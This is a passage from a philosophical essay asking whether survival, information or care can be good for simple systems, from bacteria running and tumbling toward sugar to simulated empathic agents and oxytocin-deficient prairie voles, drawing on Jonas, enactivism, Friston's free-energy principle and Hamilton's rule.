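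The 2018 description seems the most accurate. The simulation determines how long a forager lasts, but it doesn't determine whether we should measure that or, say, how far the forager travels. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss several other viability functions, including the probability that the system is in one of the states in which it can maintain itself. This would often be more natural than negative entropy, but we seldom know which states those are. They also point out that humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a person who gradually turned into a rhinoceros might count as having survived. A bird frozen solid might also score well on negative entropy.

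If caring requires only a disposition to protect or promote something, the forager comes close to caring about food, and a self-copying program comes close to caring about making copies. Even then, neither cares about preserving information in general, because the forager does nothing to maintain its sensor and the program destroys most of the information it encounters. If caring also requires being affected by how the thing fares, neither cares about anything. Until it stops, the forager behaves the same way whether its tank is full or nearly empty.

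Semantic information does not make up for what is missing. According to Bartlett and colleagues, researchers have found thresholds like the forager's in networks of simple oscillators and in Daisy-World, a model of a planet whose living things regulate its climate. It would be very surprising if an oscillator minded falling below its threshold.

The bird is different because it presumably gets hungry. But it cares about food rather than its memory, which is useful to it as a way of getting food. If someone put out enough seeds every morning, the bird could forget all its hiding places without harm. An archivist may want to preserve records for their own sake, but that attitude is unusual, and the theory gives no reason to think a bird would share it.

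Caring and viability can even conflict. Taylor's adult glow-worms have no mouthparts and live only a day or two. If we scrambled whatever information they use to find a mate, they would probably live about as long as before, so by this measure the information has little or no value to them. It could count as valuable if we treated the whole line of glow-worms as the system, but then we would be measuring the line's survival rather than the insect's. Stauffenberg is a clearer case, because he certainly cared about what he was doing. His knowledge of Hitler's movements helped to get him killed, so it had negative value when measured by his own survival.

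A longer life is also not always better for the one who lives it. A hen in a small cage may outlive one in a farmyard with foxes, but that would not mean the caged hen was better off. To decide that, we would need to know what the hens' lives are like, which a viability function does not measure.

Scrambling the memories of real birds would be cruel, because they would fail to find their stored seeds and go hungry. Sowinski and colleagues degraded the sensors of nearly two million simulated foragers, and many died much sooner as a result, but nobody has any reason to feel sorry for them.

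## A bacterium swimming towards sugar

A bacterium swimming towards sugar behaves much like the simulated forager, but it is alive, and stays alive only by constantly remaking its own parts. Some philosophers and biologists think this makes sugar good for the bacterium in a way that nothing is good for a stone. If they are right, things went well or badly for living creatures long before any could feel hungry.

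### Running and tumbling

*Escherichia coli*, which lives in our guts, is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long. It swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn anticlockwise, the bacterium runs in a fairly straight line. When they turn clockwise, it tumbles and sets off again in a more or less random direction. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

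The bacterium swims towards sugar by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration has risen, it swims straight for longer, and if it has fallen, it tumbles sooner. Biologists call this chemotaxis. The bacterium cannot see where the sugar is, and it is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends while it swims, as *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains.

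Suppose a bacterium lives in a narrow tube, where it can swim only left or right, at 20 micrometres a second. Runs towards the sugar last two seconds on average, runs away from it last one second, and each tumble is equally likely to leave it facing either way. On average, two runs take it 40 micrometres towards the sugar and 20 back, so it gets 20 micrometres closer about every three seconds without knowing which way the sugar is.

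The chemistry works like this:

1. Sugar binds to receptors near the cell's surface, which makes an enzyme called CheA less active.
2. CheA normally attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY, so the cell now has less CheY with phosphate on it.
3. CheY with phosphate makes the flagella's motors cause a tumble. With less of it, the cell keeps running.
4. Meanwhile the enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which gradually brings CheA back to its usual activity. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them when the concentration falls.

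The methyl groups are the bacterium's memory. They take a few seconds to build up, so they reflect the recent sugar concentration, while the sugar on the receptors reflects the current one. Once the concentration stops changing, the bacterium goes back to tumbling at its usual rate, which *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* calls "perfect adaptation". A bacterium in evenly sugary water therefore tumbles about as often as one in plain water.

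### Jonas on having something to lose

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that metabolism gives every organism a stake in its own future. Unlike a stone, which stays the same by keeping the same matter, an organism survives only by continually replacing its matter. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) quotes a passage in which Jonas says that an organism that ever coincided with the sum of its matter would have ceased to live. An organism doesn't depend on any particular molecules but must always find new ones, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". His *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife during the war, already describe the organism's "overwhelming interest in its own life-process".

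His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An organism exists only because of what it does.
2. If it stops, it dies.
3. So its existence is always at stake in what it does.
4. So whatever helps it to continue is good for it, and whatever hinders it is bad for it.

The first step excludes the stone, which does nothing to stay in existence. But the last step has the same weakness as the argument about the candle flame, because it assumes that continuing is good for the bacterium.

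Jonas answers that we know this from our own case. As organisms, we experience our own wish to go on living, and we can recognise the same striving in other creatures. As he puts it, "life can only be known by life". Di Paolo, reviewing Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life*, says that Jonas's account of life begins and ends with the embodied experience of concern.

This is a sensible way to learn about cats, which resemble us in their behaviour, brains and ancestry, but it is much less reliable for bacteria. We know hunger, fear and the wish to live from the inside, and a bacterium has no nervous system. It does have a metabolism, but we hardly ever feel our own. You know that your liver is breaking down and rebuilding molecules only because someone told you.

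### Why self-production is not enough

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described more exactly what a living cell does, and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which continually regenerate the network and separate the system from its surroundings. In a bacterium, metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that metabolism needs. A candle flame is not autopoietic, because it makes neither its wax nor a boundary.

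Maturana and Varela originally denied that self-production gave a cell any purpose and described living things as machines. Maturana kept this view. Villalobos and Ward contrast it with the "enactive" approach, which developed from Varela's later work and holds that organisms make sense of the world in terms of their own needs.

Varela had changed his mind by the time he and Andreas Weber wrote *Life after Kant*, which appeared the year after Varela's death. *Life after Kant* argues that organisms really do have purposes, whereas Kant thought that we cannot help describing them that way but cannot know whether the description is true. It also takes up Jonas's idea that life says "Yes!" to itself. In Weber and Varela's view, a self-producing system has the basic purpose of maintaining itself, and this gives its surroundings a meaning they would otherwise lack. Sucrose, for example, is only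 a molecule until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it as food.

In a conference paper, Barrett complains that the nature of value becomes very ambiguous at this point. Weber and Varela write that a self-produced individual is "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency". But the definition of autopoiesis doesn't mention sensation, so they have to rely on Jonas's appeal to our own experience for that part of the claim.

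Even if we set sensation aside, self-production cannot explain how one living thing could be doing better than another. Suppose one bacterium is swimming in syrup with enough stored energy for ten hours, and another is drifting into clean water with enough for ten minutes. Both are producing themselves, so they count equally as autopoietic under a definition that distinguishes only between alive and dead.

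Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed in 2005 that an organism also needs adaptivity. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) quotes his definition. An adaptive system has a boundary of viability, beyond which it falls apart. When the system is close enough to this boundary, it can tell whether a change is taking it nearer or further away, and it acts to reverse changes that are taking it nearer before it gets there.

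We can put this in terms of the bacterium's energy reserve, x, with death at x = 0. Autopoiesis requires only that x is above zero, while adaptivity requires the bacterium to respond to whether x is rising or falling. If x is low and falling, the bacterium must act to raise it. The bacterium drifting into clean water is then doing badly by a standard that its own behaviour responds to. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher (2020), in *Pregnant Agencies*, describe adaptivity as what takes us from mere physics and chemistry to a real perspective on the world. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) acknowledge that ideas like this extend the original theory of autopoiesis and perhaps depart from it.

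The definition covers only systems close to death. Andringa, Van Den Bosch and Wijermans (2015) object in *Cognition from life* that this leaves out flourishing, and they add a second kind of activity, which makes emergencies less likely. That seems right, since a bacterium in syrup still looks for more sugar.

More seriously, chemotaxis, the standard example of adaptivity, does not fit the definition very well. The sugar receptors respond to what is outside the cell, not to the cell's reserves. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. But *E. coli* has another receptor that responds to changes in its energy supply, so it may be adaptive in other ways.

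Weber and Varela would have to say that galactose is not food for the mutant, because its metabolism cannot use it. Yet the mutant swims towards galactose just as a normal bacterium does. To decide whether galactose is good for the mutant, we have to ignore what it swims towards and ask what would keep it alive.

### Stand-ins for natural selection

Evolution can explain why a bacterium would pursue something useless. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as systematic preferences and traces them back to the first cells. Like Jonas, Heylighen starts from the fact that a living thing will fall apart unless it keeps working. A river also depends on a constant flow, but gravity drives that flow from outside, and the river does nothing to find more water in a drought, whereas a plant sends its roots deeper. Heylighen thinks organisms have this kind of inner drive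 because natural selection eliminated those without it.

Natural selection is a slow and deadly way to correct mistakes. An animal that eats a poisonous berry dies, and its species may go thousands of generations without evolving to avoid the berry. If the berry tastes bitter to the animal, it spits the berry out and lives. Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for anything that, like this sense of taste, rejects a bad option before natural selection eliminates the organism.

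In Heylighen's account, evolution added these selectors in layers. The earliest was the cell membrane, which lets in useful molecules and keeps out harmful ones. Chemotaxis lets a bacterium leave a bad place before it starves or is poisoned. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain can avoid touching the thorn. Humans add beliefs, reasoning and social norms. The selectors work on different problems over different periods, and the organism never combines their results into a single score.

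A selector can go wrong because it is a substitute for natural selection. Heylighen's example is a fruit that tastes sweet but is poisonous. The mutant that swims towards galactose is in a similar position, since its receptors evolved in bacteria that could digest what they found.

This explains well why organisms behave as if their survival mattered, but it does not show that survival matters to them. Heylighen says the membrane already contains a primitive value system, but the membrane in a dialysis machine also lets out waste and keeps in what the patient needs, and nobody thinks it values anything. He could reply that the machine's membrane serves the patient, while the bacterium's serves the cell that made it. That difference is real, but it means that a mechanism for sorting good from bad has values only if it belongs to something that already has a good of its own.

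Heylighen also says that only humans and probably other mammals consciously choose goals. When he writes that an organism at the most basic level cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring, he uses "care" in the weaker sense, which requires a disposition but no feeling.

### A simulated bacterium that counts its food

A bacterium can survive without much of the information its receptors could give it. Brand, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) by applying Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of semantic information to a computer model of a bacterium running and tumbling.

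The simulated bacterium lives on a ten-by-ten grid. A moving source drops pieces of food around itself, and the food eventually vanishes. At each step, the bacterium counts the food in its own square and the eight around it, up to nine pieces. It tumbles if the count is zero or has fallen since the last step, and otherwise keeps going. Its weight starts at 1, falls by 0.05 at each step and rises by 0.2, up to 1, whenever it lands on food. It dies when its weight reaches zero, so it can last up to 20 steps without eating.

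The researchers then limited how high the bacterium could count. A bacterium that could count only to four could not tell seven pieces of food from five. They simulated 20,000 lives and defined viability as the proportion of bacteria still alive. Bacteria with a limit between four and eight survived nearly as well as those that could count to nine, but those with a limit of three or lower did much worse. Bacteria that could not move, and ate only what landed on their square, did worse than all the others except those that the researchers killed outright.

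To measure the information in bits, Brand and colleagues used the transfer entropy,

T = Σ I(Xₖ₊₁; Yₖ | Xₖ)

Here Xₖ is the bacterium's position at step k and Yₖ is where the food is. Each term measures how much the food's location reveals about the bacterium's next position once we know its present one. The semantic information is the smallest total that keeps survival after 200 steps within 10% of normal. When the source produced one piece of food per step, the bacterium could survive this well by counting to three. When it produced two or three pieces, the bacterium had to count to four, because counting only to three would not let it tell a crowded square from a very crowded one. Extra information improved survival steadily when food was scarcest, but made little difference beyond a certain point when food was plentiful.

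The simulated forager also needed only part of the information available to it. But neither the forager nor the model's bacterium produces itself. The bacterium is not adaptive in Di Paolo's sense either, because its weight doesn't affect how it moves. It swims the same way one step from death as it does just after eating. It still has semantic information, so having such information cannot be what makes sugar good for *E. coli*.

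### Is the goal in the bacterium or in us?

One objection is that the chemistry explains everything the bacterium does. Othmer, Xin and Xue (2013), in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, call its sensing machinery one of the most completely characterised signalling systems. We can follow the process from sugar to receptor to CheA to CheY to motor without having to mention that sugar is good.

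A chemical explanation of the bacterium's swimming does not by itself show that the swimming has no purpose. Someone who knew enough neuroscience could give a similar explanation of why a hungry cat cries at the cupboard, and the cat would still be hungry. Defenders of natural purposes do not claim that purposes interfere with the chemistry. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes how one group of them tries to fit mechanism and purpose into a single network of causes, in which the purpose consists in the way the parts maintain one another. But the objection does put the burden of proof on them. We have reasons beyond the cat's movements to believe it is hungry, and we would need a reason beyond the bacterium's movements to say that sugar is good for it, since chemistry already explains those movements.

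A related objection is that we read the goal into the bacterium. Cummins (2020), in *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account*, points out that the swimming cell of the enactive literature is not very different from a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile. Each reduces the gap between its present state and a target. A user sets the thermostat's target and a programmer sets the missile's, but enactivists say the cell's target is its own persistence and comes from the cell itself.

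Cummins, who is sympathetic to the enactive approach, distinguishes two ways of describing the cell. In the domain of operation, there are chemical reactions but no functions. A makes B, B makes C, and eventually something makes A again. In the domain of observation, we see a cell in a dish and say that it is swimming to get food. Talk of functions is then a useful shorthand for a causal history too long to tell. Similarly, he says the heart is a mass of pulsating cells and becomes a pump only when we consider it as part of a body that we want to keep alive.

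Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the norm is in the organism's organisation and does not depend on an observer. They are partly right. Even if nobody were observing it, a bacterium without sugar would run down and its membrane would fail, whereas the thermostat will last for years whether or not the room is warm. So it is an objective fact that sugar helps the bacterium to continue. But the claim that sugar is good for the bacterium needs a further premise, that what maintains a self-producing system is good for it.

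We could add it as a definition. Biologists could then say clearly that sugar is good for bacteria without being bad for anything else in the dish. The standard would come from the bacterium itself, unlike the standard by which oil is good for an engine. But we couldn't use this definition to determine whether there is anyone for whom things are going well.

### Cells that burst

Many organisms are very bad at living if the standard is survival. When food runs out, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can build a tough spore inside itself and then burst to release it. Some *E. coli* cells burst to release a toxin that kills competitors, which benefits their surviving relatives. Our bodies also depend on cells dying. An embryo's hand starts out shaped like a paddle, and the fingers separate because the cells between them kill themselves.

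The embryo is especially awkward for Weber and Varela. They treat the single cell as the basic self-producing (autopoietic) system, and say that a many-celled animal is not self-producing in the same way, though it inherits its cells' autonomy through its nervous system. On their view, each cell between the embryo's fingers has its own purpose of staying alive, yet it goes on to destroy itself through an elaborate procedure.

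Heylighen avoids some of these problems by including reproduction in the standard from the start. But this changes whose good the standard measures, since a cell that bursts to release a spore gets nothing from it. If we say that bursting is good because it continues the lineage, the standard comes from the history of natural selection, and metabolism no longer explains why anything is good or bad for the individual. Virenque and Mossio, who defend the view that organisms have purposes of their own, list the relation between agency and evolution among their theory's challenges in *What is Agency?* (2023).

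Enactivists can also say that survival was never the only standard. Jonas wrote that if permanence were what counted, life should not have started, since stones last longer. The question for him was what kind of thing endures. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher add that more complex organisms develop norms that can conflict with the needs of metabolism. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of smoking, a habit that sustains itself by making the smoker want to repeat it, though it may harm the body.

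These claims are reasonable when applied to people. Stauffenberg, for example, had aims that mattered more to him than his life. But the claims weaken the original argument, which started from the bacterium's need to stay alive. If a self-sustaining pattern is enough to create a norm, smoking is good by the habit's standard and bad by the body's, and we have to decide which standard determines what is good for the smoker. We usually decide by asking what the smoker cares about or how the smoker's life would go, but those questions don't seem to have answers for a bacterium.

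### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is a rival theory that tries to describe all of this with one piece of mathematics. It starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a small range of states. A fish is usually in water, and a person's temperature is usually near 37 degrees. An organism's "surprise", which it doesn't have to feel, is −log₂ p(s), where s is what the organism senses and p(s) is how probable that is for an organism of its kind. Surprise is larger when s is less probable.

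An organism cannot calculate this directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Free energy is an easier quantity that is never smaller than the surprise:

F = −log₂ p(s) + D

D, which is never negative, measures how far the organism's internal model of those causes is from the best model it could have. An organism can therefore lower F by improving its model, which reduces D, or by acting so that it senses something more probable, as a hungry animal does when it eats.

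The principle is so general that it also covers pendulums. If two pendulums hang from the same beam, each affects the other through the beam until they swing together, and we can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere active inference". They say organisms also perform "adaptive active inference", which means choosing between sequences of actions according to the free energy expected from each. This involves both getting what they prefer and finding out about their surroundings. A simulation by Tschantz and colleagues produced chemotaxis in this way.

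Some enactivists think the principle leaves out what makes organisms special. One complaint is that it ignores the histories of living things. A caterpillar turns into a moth instead of returning to the same states, whereas a system that returns to a steady state loses all trace of how it got there. Tom Froese, who co-wrote *The Problem of Meaning*, had made a version of this criticism. Another complaint, from Aguilera and colleagues, is that the mathematics works only if a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, while an agent is supposed to do the regulating.

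Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the theory might still describe systems that move between temporary patterns without settling into any of them, which would let their history make a difference. They admit they know of no models that show this.

Whichever side is right about the mathematics, we cannot use it to work out what is good for a bacterium. Improbable things are often good, such as a drop of syrup for a bacterium whose ancestors lived in thin broth. Defenders can answer that p(s) should reflect what the organism needs or prefers and not just what usually happens to it, but then the modeller has to put the preferences in at the start. Kiverstein and colleagues accept something close to this, since they say that the free-energy principle needs the enactive approach to explain why anything is meaningful to an organism.

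### What the bacterium preserves

Suppose sugar really is good for *E. coli*. Someone with a kidney infection may still take an antibiotic that kills billions of the bacteria, and hardly anyone thinks she should feel bad about it. Even if the bacteria have a standard of their own, that does not give her a reason to help them meet it.

Jonas wanted to get from biology to ethics. EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas* describes him as arguing from the meaning of life to a duty to preserve it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he supported this argument with the claim that a world containing purposes is better in itself than a world without any, which he thought we could see by intuition. Many people will agree, but the claim is an ethical premise of the kind Hume asked for, not a finding about metabolism. It also gives us a reason to prevent the end of all life, Jonas's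 main worry, but has little bearing on any particular bacterium.

The bacterium supports one part of the complexity claim, because it is by nature disposed to preserve something. It has this disposition because it produces itself, not because it is complex, since a hurricane is also complex and has no such disposition. The bacterium preserves its own organisation, in which metabolism makes the membrane and the membrane makes metabolism possible. We could call that organisation information, but we could say the same of the arrangement of a chair's legs, and preserving information would then just mean staying in one piece.

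A bacterium swimming towards sugar keeps a record of the sugar levels it met over the last few seconds in the methyl groups on its receptors, and it constantly overwrites that record. Chemotaxis would fail if it didn't, because a bacterium whose memory lasted an hour would be comparing the sugar around it with the sugar in a place it had left long ago.

A bacterium's DNA is the closest thing it has to an archive. In an appendix to an essay in *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas treated DNA as an exception to metabolism because its matter stays the same. Dheur and Saupe, in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, argue that it is not an exception, which would fit better with the rest of what Jonas said. *E. coli* repairs its DNA and copies it very accurately because it needs DNA to make proteins. When a virus injects its own DNA, many strains cut it up,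 even though it is just as rich in information.

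## Simulated agents that feel each other's hunger

A bacterium works to survive and does nothing for most of its neighbours. But many animals, all descended from single cells, feed their young, and some feed the young of others. Perhaps a system that looks after itself comes to look after others as it grows more intelligent. If so, the complexity claim would be partly right, because complex systems would come to care about one another, whether or not they cared about information.

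### The care light cone

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues make the boldest case for this idea in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022). They define stress as the gap between a system's actual state and its optimal state, care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the ability to identify stress and find ways to relieve it. This is the weaker use of "care", which does not require feeling. They even write of particles having "nano-goals".

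In physics, an event's light cone contains everything that could affect it, or that it could affect, without travelling faster than light. Doctor and colleagues borrow the term for the region of space and time that an agent can care about. A bacterium's care light cone includes the sugar around it now and a few seconds ago. A dog's is much larger, but a dog probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can care about what happens after their deaths. The care light cone differs from the physical one, which contains the states an agent can reach. A mother can worry about a son on a ship she cannot contact, and she can tread on ants without caring about them.

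Doctor and colleagues think intelligence and compassion grow together, for roughly these reasons:

1. Stress drives an agent to solve problems, so an agent that cares about more things has more problems to solve and more need of intelligence.
2. Other agents have a great many problems, so caring about them enlarges the light cone enormously.
3. A more intelligent agent is better at noticing other agents and their stress, which gives it more to care about.

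They also think the step from oneself to others is small, because it "only requires" that sensors which normally monitor the agent's own state start to face outwards.

Their best example comes from our own bodies. Many neighbouring cells are connected by channels called gap junctions, which let small molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. When an injury makes calcium surge in one cell, the calcium spreads to its neighbours. Nothing about the calcium indicates which cell was hurt, so they all respond as if they had been. Doctor and colleagues think each cell is as selfish as before, but the self now includes its neighbours. If cells lose these connections, they may go back to multiplying as single cells do, which results in cancer.

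Someone who takes the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, has the largest possible care light cone. Doctor and colleagues recommend the vow as a way of becoming more intelligent, but they accept that it does not change the physical light cone. The vow therefore gives a person at most a motive to learn, and does not immediately improve a skill such as algebra.

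Doctor and colleagues also consider two evil rivals to the bodhisattva. One vows to subjugate everyone for his own pleasure, and they reply that a single person's wants are limited and rather predictable. The other is Māra, a demon who wants nothing for himself and aims only to keep all beings from awakening. His goals are as wide as the bodhisattva's and just as concerned with others. They answer that Māra only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less intelligence than transforming them. That seems wrong, because stopping billions of resourceful beings from getting what they want would take constant ingenuity. So the light cone, which measures how far an agent's goals extend, doesn't show whether those goals are kind.

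### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

An agent might notice another's stress without being stressed by it. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, separated the two in simulations. Their agents learned by trial and error to choose actions that brought reward, and the reward came from reducing a quantity called the drive, D, which measures how far an agent's energy is from its ideal level:

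reward = β (D before − D after)

Here β is a constant. The drive is very close to what Doctor and colleagues call stress.

The simplest simulation imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes some to the other agent, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, an agent with High energy that doesn't eat has a one in ten chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it eats. The run ends when either agent has been Low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

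Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. One knew only its own energy and responded only to that. Another could also see the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. A third could not see the Partner's energy but was affected by it, which they call affective empathy, because its drive was

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth had both kinds of empathy.

An agent's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low, a difference of roughly 2.94. Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor passes the food instead of eating it, it has a one in ten chance of going hungry, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Without the coupling, it gets nothing in return, so it does better to eat, even if it can see that the Partner is starving. With the coupling, feeding the Partner lowers the Possessor's drive by half of 2.94,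 or 1.47, five times the expected increase.

Accordingly, simulated Possessors without the coupling seldom passed food, even when they could see the Partner's energy, and their runs stayed short no matter how long they trained. Possessors with the coupling kept both agents going. Those that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could see it responded more reliably when the Partner was Low.

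Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two harder environments. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from the far end of a row of five squares and carry it to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents roamed an open field, and at every step each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Selfish agents did not learn to help each other there, even though either might one day need rescuing. Coupled pairs did, and they lasted longer.

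Real animals cannot inspect each other's energy levels. In a later version of the simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave each agent an outward expression, made up of five numbers that depended on its energy. The same formula produced both agents' expressions, so a Possessor could learn how its own expression varied with its hunger and then use this to infer the Partner's hunger from the Partner's expression. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the row of squares. Where there are two figures, they are for two ways of feeding the expression into the Possessor's network.

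| Type of Possessor | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner, no coupling | 342 and 356 | 295 and 368 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observes the Partner and coupled | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

A Partner that started at its ideal energy level and never ate would last about 333 steps. A Possessor that could read the Partner's hunger but was not coupled to it kept the pair alive for about that long, no better than if it had never fed the Partner. Untrained Possessors with the coupling responded to a garbled reading of the Partner's state, yet they did much better than Possessors that read it accurately but had no coupling. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and cannot fully explain it. It did not happen in the simplest environment.

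### Why understanding is not enough

These results were inevitable. An agent rewarded only for reducing its own drive will learn to do that, and in the simplest environment anyone can prove in advance that eating is always best for an uncoupled Possessor. This limits what we can learn about animals from the simulation, but it also identifies the gap in Doctor and colleagues' argument. The Possessor with cognitive empathy has sensors that face outwards, yet it lets the Partner starve. Better sensors give an agent more information, but something else has to make it use that information to help.

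Doctor and colleagues could reply that they meant more than this, because they also speak of including others' states in an agent's own stress-reducing loops. Gap junctions work like the coupled condition, because one cell's injury affects its neighbour's own state. On this reading the experiment supports them, but they would still have to explain why greater intelligence should produce the coupling, which Yoshida and Man built into the simulation. If they had written −0.5 instead of 0.5 in the formula, the Possessor would have benefited from the Partner's hunger, and being able to read that hunger would have made it better at prolonging it, much as torturers and confidence tricksters often exploit a close understanding of their victims.

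It is also doubtful that a coupled Possessor cares about its Partner. If the researchers had given it a switch that cut the coupling, using the switch would have relieved it as surely as feeding the Partner. A woman who cares about a sick friend wants her friend to be well, so she would not think a pill that stopped her own worrying was as good as a cure.

Still, the coupled Possessor is disposed to protect something and is affected by how that thing fares, at least in the sense that a number goes up and down. The simulated forager lacked even this, since it behaved the same way whether its tank was full or nearly empty. The changes in the number give no reason to think that the Possessor feels anything.

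### Hamilton's rule

In nature, nobody chooses how much one animal's hunger should affect another, but natural selection can favour animals that help. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how in 1964. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. A gene for helping tends to spread when

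r b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for half-siblings it is 1/4. Suppose a gene makes a bird give up two chicks of its own so that its sister can raise five more. Then rb is 2.5, which is more than 2, and the gene spreads. If the bird did the same for a half-sister, rb would be only 1.25 and the gene would die out. The *E. coli* cells that burst to poison their competitors are often surrounded by near-identical relatives, so r is close to 1 and bursting can pay even if the benefit is only slightly greater than the cost.

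Researchers have seldom managed to measure all three quantities in the wild. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, did so for a population near Sheffield. Predators destroy most of these birds' nests, and some of the parents who lose their young then help to feed another pair's chicks. The calculation goes like this:

1. A helper raises each male chick's chance of joining the breeding population by 6.2 percentage points. A typical brood has 8.9 chicks, of which 53% are male, so one helper adds about 0.29 males.
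2. Helpers' average relatedness to the brood is 0.16, which makes this benefit worth 0.0467.
3. Helpers also spare the father some work, so he is likelier to survive and breed again. That adds 0.0012, for a total of 0.0479.
4. Helping lowers the helper's own chance of surviving to the next year from 0.79 to 0.56. In lost future offspring, this costs 0.0287.

The benefit exceeds the cost by about two thirds, so helping satisfies Hamilton's rule. This margin is uncertain because the estimate of 0.29 extra males has a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.53. At the bottom of that range, the total benefit would be about 0.019 and helping would not satisfy the rule. The 0.79 is also an inference, since the researchers could not observe how strong, healthy helpers would have fared if they had not helped.

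Hamilton's rule explains which dispositions spread, but not what a bird wants. It therefore doesn't show that living things care about preserving information, even though a helper's relatives carry copies of its genes. The tits recognise relatives by calls they learned when young, and Hatchwell and colleagues report that a substantial proportion of helpers feed unrelated chicks and gain nothing by it. If a tit cares about anything here, it is presumably the chicks. Similarly, people who adopt children love them without passing on any genes. Whether it matters that evolution gave us such feelings is a separate question.

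### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Hamilton's rule explains why help for relatives can evolve, but not what happens inside an animal that is attached to another. Biologists have studied this closely in prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. According to *But What Behavior?*, researchers trapping wild prairie voles tended to catch them in pairs, and often caught the same pairs again, but they usually caught nearby montane voles alone.

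For decades, the leading explanation involved the hormone oxytocin. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes experiments in which infusing oxytocin into a female's brain made her prefer a partner to a stranger, and a drug that blocked oxytocin prevented this. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptors. After a week with a mate, both males and females still preferred to huddle with that mate rather than a stranger, and they also looked after their young. Mice without the receptor cannot release milk, so they lose all their pups soon after birth. Some of the vole mothers raised pups to weaning, though the pups were fewer and lighter than normal.

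The earlier drugs may have affected other receptors too, or voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop another way of bonding, perhaps using the related hormone vasopressin. Berendzen and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they could not rule it out.

Later studies suggest that oxytocin makes voles form bonds faster and makes them choosier. Sanders, writing for the University of California, describes experiments by Annaliese Beery, Alexis Black and colleagues on friendships between voles. Normal voles prefer a companion to a stranger after about a day together, but voles without the oxytocin receptor took up to a week. When the researchers put established companions into a group, the normal voles stayed near the ones they knew at first, while those without the receptor mixed as if they had come alone. Females without the receptor pressed a lever harder to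 reach a mate than to reach a stranger, but no harder to reach a friend than a stranger.

Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* that the effects also depend on sex. On first meeting a potential mate, females without the receptor were less sociable than normal females, while males without it were more sociable than normal males. After several days with a mate, some of these males preferred a stranger. Activity in a brain region involved in reward, measured when a male first sniffed his mate, predicted which males would, though the groups were small. Long and colleagues conclude that bonds can form without the receptor but that oxytocin probably helps them form faster, which would reconcile these results with earlier ones.

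A normal prairie vole is devoted to its mate and often attacks strangers. Voles without the receptor are gentler with strangers but less attached to their friends. The hormone seems to strengthen some attachments and limit others, which does not fit the idea that care steadily extends to more individuals.

### Does complexity supply the causes?

Intelligence limits what an agent can care about, and the care light cone describes this limit well. Worrying about a grandchild's old age, for instance, requires memory, imagination and some idea of time. Within those limits, whether an agent helps others depends on more specific things, such as how its own state responds to theirs, who its relatives are and how its hormones work. For example, we can explain why montane voles live alone without supposing that they are simpler animals than prairie voles.

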